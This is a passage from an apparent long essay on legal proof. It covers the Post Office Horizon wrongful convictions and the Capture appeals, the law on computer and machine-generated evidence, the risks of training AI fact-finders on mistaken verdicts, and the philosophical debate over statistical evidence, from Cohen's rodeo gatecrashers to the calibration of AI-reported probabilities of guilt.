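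Misra was one of the few defendants who mounted a technical defence. Her expert, Professor Charles McLachlan, wrote six reports suggesting ways Horizon might have failed. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, rejected most of them and told the court that errors could not account for losses as large as hers. The defence asked three times for the case to be halted because of missing disclosure, and was refused each time. Days before the trial, staff from Fujitsu and the Post Office had discussed a fault affecting about 40 branches. An internal note had warned that news of it could give branches "ammunition to blame Horizon". The fault was in a newer version of the software and could not have caused her losses, but it was directly relevant to whether the jury should believe Horizon was sound. In October 2010 the jury convicted her of stealing £74,609, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in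 prison. A Post Office lawyer wrote that he hoped the case would deter others from "jumping on the Horizon bashing bandwagon".

In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister, advised the Post Office that Jenkins had known of two faults since 2010 and had left them out of his witness statements. Clarke said that the Post Office had breached its duties as a prosecutor and that some people already convicted in its prosecutions were entitled to the information. Less than three weeks later he wrote again because he had heard that someone had ordered minutes of meetings about Horizon's faults to be shredded. The appellants first saw his July advice in November 2020.

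The failure to disclose known faults did more damage than the repeal of section 69, and keeping the section might not have prevented many of the convictions. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that anyone familiar with a computer's operation could vouch for it, and accepted a store detective's evidence about shop tills. Fujitsu employees supplied statements of that sort in Horizon prosecutions anyway. The old rule would have made the Post Office show from the start that Horizon was working properly, which would have helped defendants who did not know that they could challenge the software. But a confident and incomplete statement from Fujitsu would probably have been enough.

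### How the convictions came undone

The High Court was the first body to establish that Horizon was unreliable, but it was hearing a civil claim and had no power over any conviction. In *Bates v Post Office*, more than 500 sub-postmasters led by Alan Bates sued over their contracts and losses. Mr Justice Fraser gave judgment on the contracts in March 2019 and on the software that December. He found 25 faults that could have affected branch accounts, and 22 of those faults had left a lasting effect. He called the original version of Horizon "not remotely robust". The Post Office had settled the claim a few days before the second judgment.

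The next decision was for the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), an independent public body that investigates possible miscarriages of justice in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Convicted sub-postmasters had been applying to it since about March 2015, and it waited for Fraser's findings. The CCRC can send a case to an appeal court if it sees a "real possibility" that the court would not uphold the conviction. Because this test depends on what the court would decide, a commissioner who believes an applicant must still refuse a referral if the judges would probably uphold the conviction. Applicants must normally have appealed already, and only two of the 42 had. The CCRC can waive that requirement in exceptional circumstances, and the Post Office accepted that these were exceptional.

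In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions. It held that the prosecutions were an abuse of process, both because the defendants could not have had a fair trial and because bringing the cases at all was an affront to the conscience of the court. The Post Office had conceded the first ground in all 39 cases but the second, more serious one in only four. The judges found that both applied in all 39. They said that the Post Office had in effect tried to reverse the burden of proof by treating Horizon's figure as a real loss and leaving defendants to show otherwise. For example, investigators asked Tracy Felstead, who was 19 when a judge sent her to a young offender institution, to demonstrate how she had not stolen the money.

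Neither ground depends on whether the appellant was innocent. Jacqueline McDonald had pleaded guilty to theft, and the CCRC thought her case finely balanced because there was significant evidence against her. The court quashed her convictions because the prosecution had relied on Horizon data and had no independent proof that any money was missing. Three of the 42 appellants lost because the cases against them did not depend on Horizon. Stanley Fell, for example, had said in his defence statement that he used Post Office money to keep his shop afloat. The case against Wendy Cousins concerned claims for benefit payments, and there was no shortfall in her accounts. The judges decided the appeals on the quality of the evidence, and for most of the 39 who won, they made no finding about whether the person had taken anything.

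### Parliament clears the rest

By early 2024 the courts had overturned about a hundred convictions, and hundreds more still stood. That January, ITV broadcast a drama about the scandal, *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, and public anger grew. In May Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024. The Act was meant to overturn about 900 convictions, according to Flinders in *UK government risks ‘perpetuating’ Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals*.

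The Act quashed convictions by category, without any application or hearing. It covered theft, fraud, false accounting and similar offences allegedly committed between September 1996 and the end of 2018 in connection with a post office business. The convicted person had to have been running or working in a branch that was using Horizon at the time. The Act excluded convictions that the Court of Appeal had already upheld, including those of Fell, Cousins and the third unsuccessful appellant, Neelam Hussain. Scotland passed its own version.

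Lawyers objected that deciding who is guilty is the courts' job. They warned that a Parliament that can quash the convictions of sympathetic defendants could later do the same for its political friends. They also pointed out that judges had shown in 2021 that they could tell Horizon cases from others. The Act was also bound to clear some people who had stolen. The government admitted this but considered the Act justified anyway. It required people claiming compensation under the Act to sign a statement that they had not committed the offence, and warned that they could be prosecuted for fraud if the statement was false.

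Supporters replied that ordinary appeals were too slow and demanded too much of the people convicted. Some of them had died, others wanted nothing more to do with courts, and many case files no longer existed. Parliament was also extending a ruling judges had already made about the same prosecutor and software.

The 2021 appeals allow a rough estimate of how many sound convictions the Act quashed. Three of the 42 appellants, or about 7%, had convictions that did not depend on Horizon, and the same share of 900 is about 64 people. The real number could be much higher, because people with strong cases were more likely to apply and the CCRC had already screened them. Even if it was three times as high, the Act would have cleared 192 people whose convictions were sound and 708 whose convictions were not. That is well within Blackstone's ratio of ten guilty people freed for each innocent person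 spared.

The constitutional objection is harder to dismiss, since a good result does not show that Parliament was the right body to produce it. As a concession to the judges, Parliament excluded convictions that the Court of Appeal had upheld, including Fell's. Oddly, someone as guilty as the court believed Fell to be now has a clean record if they never appealed.

### Capture, the earlier software

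Before Horizon, some branches used an accounting program called Capture. In 2024 the investigation firm Kroll found a reasonable likelihood that it had also created false shortfalls. Campaigners want Parliament to quash the Capture convictions as well, but the government has left them to the CCRC and the courts. Jason Stockwood, a minister, told the House of Lords that the 2024 Act had followed more than 100 successful Horizon appeals, while no court had yet overturned a Capture conviction.

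The CCRC has now referred three of them to the Court of Appeal. Patricia Owen's case went first, in October 2025. She was convicted of theft in 1998, although her solicitors had obtained a consultants' report in 1997 that identified several faults in Capture. She died in 2003. Steve Marston's case followed in March 2026, and in November the CCRC announced the referral of Narinder Aujla, who served a four-month sentence over a £10,000 loss. It has also referred Gareth Snow, whose case involved a different early system and who admitted falsifying his accounts. Altogether it had received 40 applications about systems older than Horizon, of which it had turned down 21 and was still reviewing 12.

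Flinders reported in May 2026 that the Post Office was opposing all three appeals then before the court (*Post Office to contest Capture conviction appeal despite chairman support for overturning*). Its chairman, Nigel Railton, had told MPs in January that legislation should overturn the Capture convictions together. Christopher Hodges, who chairs the board that advises the government on compensation, argued in the *Horizon Compensation Advisory Board letter to Post Office* that it was "entirely inappropriate" for the company to oppose cases that the CCRC had investigated and referred. The Post Office replied to critics that its role was to help the court with unusual legal and factual questions.

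The court set a timetable running to October 2026. Post Office Scandal's *Court of Appeal Capture (and APT) directions hearing* reports that the presiding judge, Lord Justice Edis, thought a full hearing unlikely before 2027. At the same session, the judges refused Simon Edgecombe permission to appeal against his 1983 conviction, which did not involve a computer, because no papers from the case had survived. The government has since ordered an independent investigation into the other software the Post Office used before Horizon, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

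Stockwood's distinction has some force, because when Parliament acted on Horizon it could rely on Fraser's long technical findings and the Court of Appeal's ruling, and nothing comparable exists for Capture. But requiring individual proof after nearly 30 years favours applicants whose papers happened to survive. Owen's solicitors kept a report from 1997, but a sub-postmaster who threw everything away after leaving prison may have been just as innocent.

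### Innocence after a fair trial: *Herrera v. Collins*

The Horizon appellants won because the prosecutor had made their trials unfair. The question is harder when a prisoner had a fair trial and later finds evidence of innocence. The US Supreme Court considered such a case in *Herrera v. Collins* (1993). A Texas jury had convicted Leonel Herrera in 1982 of murdering a police officer, and he then pleaded guilty to murdering a second officer. Ten years later he produced sworn statements that his brother, who had since died, had killed both men. Texas allowed only 30 days to seek a new trial based on new evidence, so he turned to the federal courts.

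The justices ruled against Herrera by six votes to three. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that federal courts review state convictions to correct breaches of the Constitution, and that new evidence of innocence does not by itself show one. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that executing someone who made a "truly persuasive" showing of innocence would be unconstitutional if the state offered no way to raise it. He added that the threshold would be extraordinarily high and that Herrera's late and inconsistent statements fell far short of it. Other prisoners could ask for executive clemency, meaning a pardon or a reduced sentence from a governor or the president. Justice Harry Blackmun dissented, writing that executing a person who can show innocence "comes perilously close to simple murder". Texas executed Herrera less than four months after the ruling.

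American law would have given the Horizon defendants a better argument than Herrera had. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), a prosecutor who withholds important favourable evidence violates the defendant's constitutional rights, although those who pleaded guilty would have found it harder to rely on that rule. *Herrera* leaves the least protection for a person wrongly convicted after a fair trial.

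Rehnquist defended this result partly on grounds of accuracy. Witnesses forget and die and exhibits disappear, so a second trial ten years later may be less reliable than the first. Paul Bator, an American law professor, had argued more generally in *Finality in Criminal Law and Federal Habeas Corpus for State Prisoners* (1963) that any court can be mistaken, including the one that reviews the first court's work. If the mere possibility of error justified another hearing, no case would ever end. Finality also gives both sides a reason to present their best evidence at trial, and it spares victims and witnesses from repeating their testimony for years.

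Bator's argument works against reopening a case merely because an error is possible, but it is much weaker when a prisoner has specific new evidence that the verdict was false. The federal judge Henry Friendly made roughly this distinction in *Is Innocence Irrelevant?* (1970). He wanted to restrict most repeated challenges to convictions, except those from prisoners with a plausible claim of innocence. The claim that evidence decays is also only partly true of digital evidence. By 2021 the full keystroke records from Hamilton's branch no longer existed, but Fujitsu's error logs did, and they showed more about Horizon than any jury had heard. In cases like hers, an early deadline for challenging convictions would have left the less accurate finding in place.

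Clemency is a poor substitute for a court in such cases. A governor can weigh innocence without the limits that bind judges. But a governor need not investigate, give reasons or treat similar prisoners alike, and may be facing an election. A review commission has investigators, applies a published test and can send the case to a court. The Criminal Cases Review Commission has referred more than 900 cases since 1997. North Carolina set up a commission for claims of factual innocence in 2006, but most American states have nothing similar.

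### New rules for evidence from machines

In January 2025 the UK government asked for views on whether the presumption about computers was still fit for purpose. It asked how difficult the presumption was to rebut and whether other countries require someone to certify software before courts rely on it. It proposed that any reform cover evidence that software generates, including the output of accounting programs, automated fraud detection and AI. The reform would exclude text messages, photographs, breathalyser readings and reports of a phone's contents, because the government regarded them as material that a device merely captures or records. Without such a limit, prosecutors might have to prove that every phone used in evidence was reliable.

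The line is blurred, because a breathalyser calculates its reading from a measurement and a phone's software sharpens and combines images to make a photograph. A better test might be whether an undetected fault could produce the fact that the prosecution needs to prove. *Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence* (2020), by Paul Marshall and colleagues, proposed a two-stage procedure. The party relying on the software would first disclose the software's known faults, its record of changes and how the organisation managed it. If that disclosure was inadequate or cast doubt on the software, the party would have to prove that the evidence was reliable. This procedure would have helped Misra far more than a certificate from Fujitsu, because her expert had to guess at faults that Fujitsu had already recorded.

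American rule-makers addressed the problem through the law on expert witnesses. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that calls an expert must show that the testimony is likely to help the fact-finder, rests on sufficient facts, and applies reliable methods reliably. A party that offers a program's output without calling an expert might avoid these requirements. Proposed Rule 707, which the federal judiciary published for comment in August 2025, was meant to prevent this. It applied to "machine-generated evidence" offered "without an expert witness" that would come under Rule 702 if a witness gave it. The court could admit such evidence "only if it satisfies the requirements of Rule 702(a)-(d)". The rule exempted "the output of simple scientific instruments".

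The Justice Department's representative was the only member of the drafting committee to vote against the proposal. Some critics thought it unnecessary because a party would usually need an expert to satisfy Rule 702. Others feared that it would encourage lawyers to offer AI output without a witness the other side could question. The draft also left judges to decide which instruments are "simple". In June 2026 the rule-makers returned the draft for further study.

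The proposed Rule 707 might have done little to help the sub-postmasters. A judge could have treated Horizon's balances as ordinary business records, which do not need an expert. At Misra's trial Fujitsu's engineer did testify, so Rule 707 would not have applied. Rule 702 would have required the judge to examine the engineer's methods, but the judge could have examined only what the parties disclosed.

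### Verdicts as training data

Developers training an AI system to judge cases need examples with correct answers, and past verdicts are the obvious source. Until 2020, nearly every verdict in a Horizon prosecution would have given the system an incorrect answer to learn from.

A model trained on criminal case files in 2012 would have learned that a Horizon shortfall almost always leads to a conviction. It would also have learned that defendants who complain about Horizon are usually guilty, since nearly all of them had been convicted. The model would then have scored very well when tested on verdicts it had not seen, because those verdicts contained the same mistake.

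The Post Office had already reasoned this way without AI. In 2010, a senior manager's report cited the Post Office's record of successful prosecutions to support the view that the sub-postmasters were guilty and Horizon was sound. In January 2012, the board heard that the Post Office had won every criminal case in which it had used evidence based on Horizon's integrity, although juries had acquitted a few sub-postmasters. The Court of Appeal observed that each conviction based on Horizon evidence seemed to strengthen the case for Horizon.

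Nobody knows how common wrongful convictions are in general, but there is a careful estimate for people sentenced to death in the United States. In *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* (2014), Samuel Gross, Barbara O'Brien and colleagues studied the 7,482 people sentenced to death there between 1973 and 2004. By the end of 2004, 117 of them, or 1.6%, had been exonerated. That figure understates the error rate, because lawyers and courts examine a case intensively while the prisoner faces execution but largely lose interest once a court reduces the sentence to life imprisonment. More than a third of the group had had their death sentences reduced and were still in prison.

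The researchers therefore borrowed a method that doctors use to estimate survival when some patients drop out of a study. They estimated that 4.1% of the prisoners would have been exonerated within 21 years if all of them had stayed under threat of execution, with a margin of error from 2.8% to 5.2%. They consider this a conservative estimate of the share who were innocent, because some wrongful convictions go undetected even under the closest scrutiny. A few exonerated prisoners may have been guilty, but the researchers think a larger number of innocent prisoners were missed. The estimate does not apply to theft or fraud, where most defendants plead guilty and hardly anyone re-examines the evidence.

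Even an error rate of that size can make a test of an AI system misleading if the test uses verdicts as the correct answers. If 41 of 1,000 convictions are wrong, a model that reproduces every verdict scores 100%, while a model that correctly identifies all 41 innocent people scores 95.9%, because the test counts those 41 answers as mistakes. A developer who relied on the scores would choose the model that is less accurate about who is guilty.

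Correcting the labels when courts quash convictions helps, but the corrections come late. Hamilton's took more than 13 years. Owen, Marston and Aujla remain convicted, so a database compiled today would still list them as guilty of theft. Even the corrected labels are not a record of what happened. The Court of Appeal cleared McDonald because her prosecution was an abuse, and the 2024 Act cleared everyone in a category, including some who had stolen.

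Whether this matters depends on what the system is for. A system that forecasts verdicts needs the original verdicts, including the mistaken ones. A system that estimates what happened needs cases whose facts are established independently of the verdict, such as by DNA evidence or because researchers staged the events. A system that applies the law to the record could have convicted Misra even if it had been trained perfectly. The jury heard a Fujitsu engineer rule out the software as the cause of her losses, and neither the jury nor her own expert knew what the engineer had left out.

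AI could have been more useful outside the courtroom. Hamilton, McDonald and Janet Skinner together made hundreds of calls to the helplines, and people with no criminal record were reporting unexplained losses all over the country, but each jury saw only one defendant and one shortfall. A system that compared the call logs, Fujitsu's error reports and the prosecution files might have shown within a few years that the software was a more likely explanation than a wave of theft by trusted employees. The Post Office had a legal duty to follow such leads but a strong interest in finding nothing, so someone else, such as the CCRC or an independent prosecutor, would have had to run the search.

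## The rodeo gatecrashers: when a high probability is not enough

The Horizon juries trusted a figure without knowing how often it was wrong. In a well-known thought experiment, everyone knows the exact chance of error, and most people still think a court should not rule against someone on that basis. The British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described it in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). Of the 1,000 people in the seats at a rodeo, only 499 paid, and the other 501 climbed over the fence. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can say whether a particular spectator, A, paid or climbed. If the organisers sue A for the price of admission, the probability that A did not pay is 50.1%, just above the civil standard of "more likely than not".

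Cohen thought it "manifestly unjust" that A should lose. If A is liable, so is everyone else in the seats, and the organisers could collect 1,000 admission fees on top of the 499 they already have. According to *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification* (2023), almost all of the hundreds of articles on the puzzle focus on Cohen's example.

### Counting the mistakes

Suppose admission costs £10 and the organisers sue all 1,000 spectators. The court could make everyone pay, make nobody pay, or charge each spectator 50.1% of the price.

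| Judgment | Wrong judgments | Total size of the errors | Organisers' takings, with the 499 fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays £10 | 499 | £4,990 | £14,990 |
| Nobody pays | 501 | £5,010 | £4,990 |
| Everyone pays £5.01 | 1,000 | about £5,000 | £10,000 |

Holding everyone liable based on the probability makes two fewer mistakes than holding nobody liable, but it gives the organisers £4,990 more than a full house of honest customers would have paid. The compromise gives them exactly the right total but gets every individual case wrong.

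The narrow margin does not explain why people object. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) describes a version in which only ten of the 1,000 people in a stadium bought tickets. Each spectator is 99% likely to be a gatecrasher, and holding everyone liable would make ten mistakes, compared with 990 if no one were held liable. Yet a judgment against any one of them on that basis still seems wrong. Shaviro's *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice* discusses a criminal case invented by Harvard law professor Charles Nesson, in which 24 of the 25 prisoners in a yard murder a guard while the other hides in a shed. Each prisoner is 96% likely to be a murderer, which is above the 91% threshold that follows from Blackstone's ratio, but many people would still refuse to convict any of them without further evidence.

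People also accept some findings that are as likely to be wrong as the ones they object to. Suppose a bus injures someone, and a witness who is right 70% of the time says it belonged to the Blue Bus Company. Courts readily accept such witnesses. If there is no witness but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area, courts will typically refuse to hold it liable, although a finding against it would be no more likely to be wrong. Anyone who defends this practice has to explain what the witness adds.

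### A verdict about what happened

Cohen blamed ordinary probability, in which the chances of a claim and its denial add up to 100%, so any weakness in A's case counts as strength in the organisers' case. He wanted courts to judge the strength of each side's case separately. At the rodeo both cases are weak, so the organisers, who bear the burden of proof, lose. Most people want this result, but in the stadium with 990 gatecrashers it means 980 more mistakes than holding everyone liable. Cohen's account of probability does not explain why those extra mistakes are worth accepting.

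Nesson (1986), in *Agent Orange Meets the Blue Bus*, argued that a court must reach a conclusion about a past event that people can accept as an account of what happened. A company's share of the buses supports a conclusion only about a class of accidents. Likewise, a judgment against A would declare that A climbed the fence, but the evidence supports the same declaration equally well for everyone in the seats. If the court declared this of all 1,000 people, it would know that 499 of the declarations were false.

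Nesson's view can also make a case easier to prove. His article concerns John Lilley, an American serviceman who handled the herbicide Agent Orange in Vietnam and later died of leukaemia. A judge dismissed the claim because no acceptable study of veterans had linked the herbicide to such illnesses. Nesson thought a jury should have heard from the doctor who had reviewed Lilley's exposure and symptoms and blamed dioxin, a poison in the herbicide. The jury could then have relied on the doctor's judgment about Lilley to reach a verdict that population statistics could not yet support.

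The problem with this view is that people can accept a false verdict as easily as a true one. Seema Misra's conviction was a definite but false statement about what she had done, and it stood for more than ten years. A court that relies on witnesses who are right 70% of the time also knows that about 30 in every 100 of its findings are false, though it issues those findings separately.

### Evidence with a causal link to the defendant

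The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson located the difference in causes. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), she imagined a Mrs Smith whom a weaving taxi forces off the road at night. Red Cab runs six of every ten taxis in town, so it is 60% likely that the taxi was one of theirs. Thomson thought that people who hesitate to hold Red Cab liable want evidence with a suitable causal connection to the alleged fact, which could take several forms:

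- The fact explains the evidence. A witness says the taxi looked red, and it looked red because it was red.
- The evidence explains the fact. Red Cab gave its drivers a party that evening, and they got drunk.
- Something else explains both. A red taxi with a drunk driver hit a parked car four blocks further on, and the driver's drunkenness explains both accidents.

At the rodeo, the headcount and the gate money are good causal evidence that 501 people climbed the fence, because the climbing explains the shortfall. They are not causal evidence that A was one of them, but a photograph of A on the fence would be. Statistics can also be causal evidence about an individual. If the racial make-up of an employer's workforce differs sharply from that of the local population, an intention to discriminate could explain both the figures and the rejection of a particular applicant.

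Thomson admitted that it is hard to say why the causal link should matter. Her answer begins with a lottery in which Alfred knows that Bert holds five of the 100 tickets, so he is 95% sure that Bert will lose. Even if Bert loses, Alfred did not know that he would, because Alfred's reason did not guarantee it and he was right only by luck. Thomson thought that a jury, whose verdict leads directly to a penalty, should not be right only by luck. A jury that convicts on a coin toss treats even a guilty defendant unjustly.

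She applied this to two men, Tice and Simonson, who independently fire shotguns at a third man, Summers. Tice fires 95 pellets and Simonson fires five, and a single pellet kills Summers. Tice is guilty of at least attempted murder, and there is a 95% chance he is guilty of murder. Thomson would still not convict him of murder, because a guilty verdict would be right only by luck.

Her account fits the rodeo and the buses well, but it gives the defendant no extra protection against mistakes. In a civil case, her jurors need only think it more likely than not that they have a guarantee. If a witness is 60% reliable, there is a 40% chance that the guarantee does not exist and the company pays for somebody else's accident. That is no better for the company than the same risk based on its share of the taxis.

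### What if A had paid?

Enoch and colleagues start from a similar puzzle about knowledge but propose a different test, sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would probably not have held it had it been false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably not have named Blue Bus, so a finding based on the witness is sensitive. A finding based on the company's 70% market share is not sensitive, because the share would have been the same whichever company owned the bus.

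Cohen's exact numbers cause a problem for this test. Suppose that A did climb the fence. Had he paid instead, 500 people would have paid and 500 would not. The probability that he had not paid would have been exactly 50%, which is not "more likely than not", so A would have won. The finding against him is therefore technically sensitive, but only because of the exact count. With 502 gatecrashers, A would lose whether he paid or not. The legal scholar Michael Pardo prefers to ask whether a finding could easily have been false, a test called safety, which does not depend on the exact count in this way. *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (Enoch and Spectre, 2019) defends sensitivity against him.

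Enoch and colleagues propose this test of knowledge but deny that the law should value knowledge for its own sake. They ask readers to choose a criminal justice system for their children. One system convicts only on evidence that can support knowledge, while the other is less philosophically respectable but convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism.

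They distrust bare statistics for a practical reason, adapted from Chris Sanchirico's work on character evidence. Suppose John is outside the stadium, deciding whether to buy a ticket. If courts rely on the headcount, his choice barely affects whether he is held liable, so the law gives him almost no reason to pay. Individual evidence gives him a reason, because a camera is much more likely to film him on the fence if he climbs it.

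To settle Cohen's case, the argument must also include the organisers' incentives. If courts make everyone pay after the event, an honest spectator spends £20 and a gatecrasher spends £10. If courts make nobody pay, the figures are £10 and nothing. Gatecrashing saves £10 under both rules, so refusing to rely on the headcount does not by itself encourage anyone to pay. If the headcount is enough proof, however, the organisers can take £14,990 without printing a ticket. If it isn't, they have good reason to print tickets next time, and spectators then have a reason to buy them.

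Laurence Tribe had made this point about buses in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971). If a company's 80% share of the blue buses were enough for injured people to win against it, they would have no reason to look for better evidence. The company would pay for 100% of the unexplained accidents, however carefully its drivers drove. This explanation is the most convincing because it identifies a harm beyond the philosophical defect, but it applies only where the rule affects how people behave. Enoch and colleagues accept that elsewhere they have no practical reason to distrust statistics.

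### Tribe's case against numbers in court

Tribe was responding to Michael Finkelstein and William Fairley, who proposed that jurors combine evidence using Bayes' theorem, a formula for updating a probability given new information. In their example, police find a palm print like the defendant's on a murder weapon, and one person in 1,000 has such a print. A juror who had put the chance of guilt at 25% should then raise it to 99.7%.

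Tribe pointed out that this calculation leaves out two possibilities. The killer might have worn gloves or wiped the knife, and somebody might have planted the defendant's knife at the scene. If each has a probability of 10%, the answer falls to about 75%. Nobody has data on either possibility, so even experts are tempted to leave them out, and the jury sees a precise number that ignores these doubts. Tribe also feared that numbers would draw attention to identity and away from intention, which is harder to measure.

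Tribe's other objections would apply even if the numbers were right. Jurors who have to state a probability of guilt early in a trial can't also suspend judgment until they have heard the defence. A jury that convicts at 95% tells the defendant that it has measured a one-in-twenty chance that he is innocent and decided to accept it. Tribe knew that courts convict innocent people anyway, but he still saw value in a system that aims at certainty and does not set an acceptable rate of wrongful convictions in advance.

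The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives some replies. Jurors who understand numbers should be less intimidated by them, so better training may remedy the confusion. Even if no juror uses a threshold, it can help the system's designers see how many mistakes of each kind to expect. A defendant might also reasonably prefer to know about a one-in-twenty doubt, since his lawyer could then argue about it.

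### What courts have done

In *People v. Collins* (1968), a prosecutor used the kind of figures Tribe feared. An elderly woman was robbed in California, and witnesses described a white woman with a blonde ponytail who got into a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and moustache. Police arrested a couple who seemed to match. The prosecutor had a mathematics instructor assume a probability for each feature, such as one in ten for a yellow car and one in 1,000 for an interracial couple in a car. Multiplying the six figures gave one in 12 million. The prosecutor presented this as the chance that the couple were innocent, and the jury convicted them.

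The California Supreme Court overturned the conviction. No evidence supported the six figures, and the features overlapped, since many men with beards also have moustaches. The witnesses might also have been mistaken, or the robbers disguised. The prosecutor's worst mistake was to confuse the chance that a random couple would match with the chance that a matching couple was innocent. If 24 million couples could have committed the robbery, about two of them would match, and the chance that a given matching couple was innocent would be about one in two. The court said that it had no general objection to mathematics as an aid to finding facts. (Tribe had helped to draft the opinion as a law clerk, which he did not disclose until 2004.)

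*Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945) more closely resembles the rodeo case. A bus injured a woman on a Massachusetts street where only one company had a franchise to run a bus line. The state's highest court held that she could not win, because the evidence showed at most that "mathematical chances" somewhat favoured her claim. Nobody had presented any statistics, and Thomson suggests that the court's real objection was the lack of a causal link to the company. In a 1940 case, a Massachusetts judge had required "actual belief" in the fact, based on the evidence. He wrote that even if most new cars are coloured, this does not justify finding that an undescribed new car was not black.

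Courts have not been entirely consistent. In *Kaminsky v. Hertz Corp.* (1980), a Michigan appeals court accepted evidence that Hertz owned 90% of the yellow trucks with its logo. The ruling can still fit Thomson's theory, because Hertz's ownership of a truck would explain why the truck had the logo.

### The probabilists' replies

Probabilists, who think that a sufficiently high probability is what legal proof requires, have a good reply to Cohen's original case. The organisers' failure to produce anything about A is itself evidence. Suppose that, with reasonable effort, they could find a witness or a photograph for 40% of the people who climbed, and for nobody who paid. If they find nothing about A, the probability that he climbed falls to

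(0.501 × 0.6) / (0.501 × 0.6 + 0.499) = 0.376, or about 38%.

A probabilist can then find for A without any special theory of evidence. Tribe made a similar point about the bus company. He thought that if a plaintiff offers only market share and has no good explanation for the lack of better evidence, a rational jury may put the probability of the plaintiff's claim below 50%.

The reply fails if, as Cohen stipulated, no further evidence could exist, because the court can then infer nothing from its absence. It also fails when the starting probability is high. With 990 gatecrashers in the stadium, the same calculation reduces the probability only from 99% to about 98%. A probabilist then has to hold John liable and explain away the feeling that this is unjust. The feeling might come partly from seeing a number stated openly, as Shaviro suggests, since an equally unreliable witness does not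 testify in percentages.

DNA evidence is the probabilists' other main example. Suppose a laboratory reports that the defendant's profile matches the sample from the scene and that one unrelated person in a billion would match by chance. If five million people could have committed the crime, the expected number of chance matches among them is 0.005, so the match alone makes it about 99.5% likely that the sample came from the defendant. Courts convict on such evidence. In *Rehabilitating Statistical Evidence*, Ross (2021) observes that courts increasingly face purely statistical evidence because of DNA profiling, and defends its use against philosophers who would apply the standards of individual knowledge to courts.

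But DNA differs from the headcount. Enoch and colleagues point out that the laboratory would probably not have found the defendant's profile at the scene if he had not been there. Thomson could add that the defendant's presence caused the match. The DNA statistics measure how strongly a trace points to him, whereas at the rodeo there is no trace of A. The DNA example therefore defeats the claim that courts should never convict on statistics, but not the claim that they need something connecting the particular defendant to the act.

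### Two ways for an AI system to reach 95%

Suppose an AI fact-finder reads a case file and reports that the defendant is 95% likely to be guilty. The system is well calibrated if it is right in 95 of every 100 cases in which it reports that figure. Courts would have good reason to want calibration, since a system that reported 95% and was right only 70% of the time would be dangerous. But a well-calibrated system may still be unable to distinguish the guilty from the innocent. A program given only the fact that 990 of the 1,000 people in the stadium had climbed in would report a 99% chance of gatecrashing for each of them, and it would be perfectly calibrated.

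Suppose two programs assess the same 1,000 defendants, 950 of whom are guilty, in a court that convicts when the probability of guilt is above 91%. One program reports 95% for everybody. The other examines the evidence in each case and reports 99% for 900 defendants, of whom 891 are guilty, and 59% for the remaining 100, of whom 59 are guilty.

| | Convicted | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted |
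|---|---|---|---|
| Reports 95% for everybody | 1,000 | 50 | 0 |
| Reports 99% or 59% | 900 | 9 | 59 |

Both programs are perfectly calibrated, so they would look equally good if a developer published only their calibration. A program can also be calibrated for a whole crowd and wrong about each group within it. If 150 of the 500 people near the rodeo gate climbed in and 351 of the 500 near the fence did, a program that reports 50.1% for everyone is right on average, but its figure is far too high for the people near the gate and far too low for those near the fence. And if the developer measured calibration against past verdicts, such as those in the Horizon cases, the 95% is an estimate of what courts would decide, not of what happened.

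Even two accurate figures of 95% for a single defendant can rest on quite different evidence. Suppose half of a crowd climbed in, so the odds that A did are even, and a camera catches someone who looks like A on the fence. If such footage is 19 times as likely when A climbed in as when he paid, the odds become 19 to 1, or 95%. Now suppose that 950 people in a crowd of 1,000 climbed in and there is no footage. The odds that A climbed in are 19 to 1 before anyone considers evidence about him, and nothing in the file changes them. The likelihood ratio is the factor by which evidence changes the odds. It is 19 for the footage and 1 for a file that contains nothing about A.

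A court could therefore require an AI system to report the starting odds separately from the effect of any traces of the defendant's own conduct. It should not tell the system to ignore the starting odds, because they can protect innocent people. If only ten of 1,000 spectators climbed in, the same footage of A makes it 16% likely that he did. A sensible rule would let facts about similar people count against a finding of liability, but would let them support one only alongside traces of the defendant's own conduct. A truth-first thinker will object that in the stadium this rule lets 990 gatecrashers go to protect ten honest people, and it does. The rule is easier to justify when better evidence could have been collected, because it then gives somebody a reason to collect it.

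Ho argues that a conviction requires justified belief in guilt, and a high probability does not guarantee that belief. A person can be 95% sure that a lottery ticket will lose without believing outright that it will. On Ho's account, a judge who only noted that a program's figure was above the threshold would not yet have a reason to convict. The judge would have to examine the evidence behind the figure and come to believe that the defendant is guilty.

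The file may also omit something important, as it did in Misra's case. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a calculation by Norman Fenton and Martin Neil about Sally Clark, an English mother convicted of murdering two of her sons. Using the evidence at her trial, they put the probability of her guilt at about 70%. When they added later evidence that one boy had been ill, it fell below 0.5%. A system that read only the trial evidence might be well calibrated across many cases and still be badly wrong about hers.

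Traces and facts about similar people are not always easy to separate. *The Probative Values and Pitfalls of Drug Courier Profiles as Probabilistic Evidence* (Yin, 2022) describes a traveller, Jones, who flies from Detroit to Los Angeles and starts back the same day. He pays cash for a one-way ticket and carries only two shoulder bags. Federal agents stop him because he fits a profile of drug couriers. Jones's short stay is his own conduct, and a delivery of drugs would explain it, so on Thomson's account it is some evidence about him in particular. But every passenger on the flight started in the same city known for drugs. If a program combined these facts into one score, a judge could not see the difference between them.

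The score could still be useful before trial. Agents need much less evidence to stop and question Jones than a court needs to convict him, and a lawful search of his bags could replace a guess about people like him with evidence of what he was carrying.

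## Evidence the decision-maker must ignore: experiments on judges, jurors and AI

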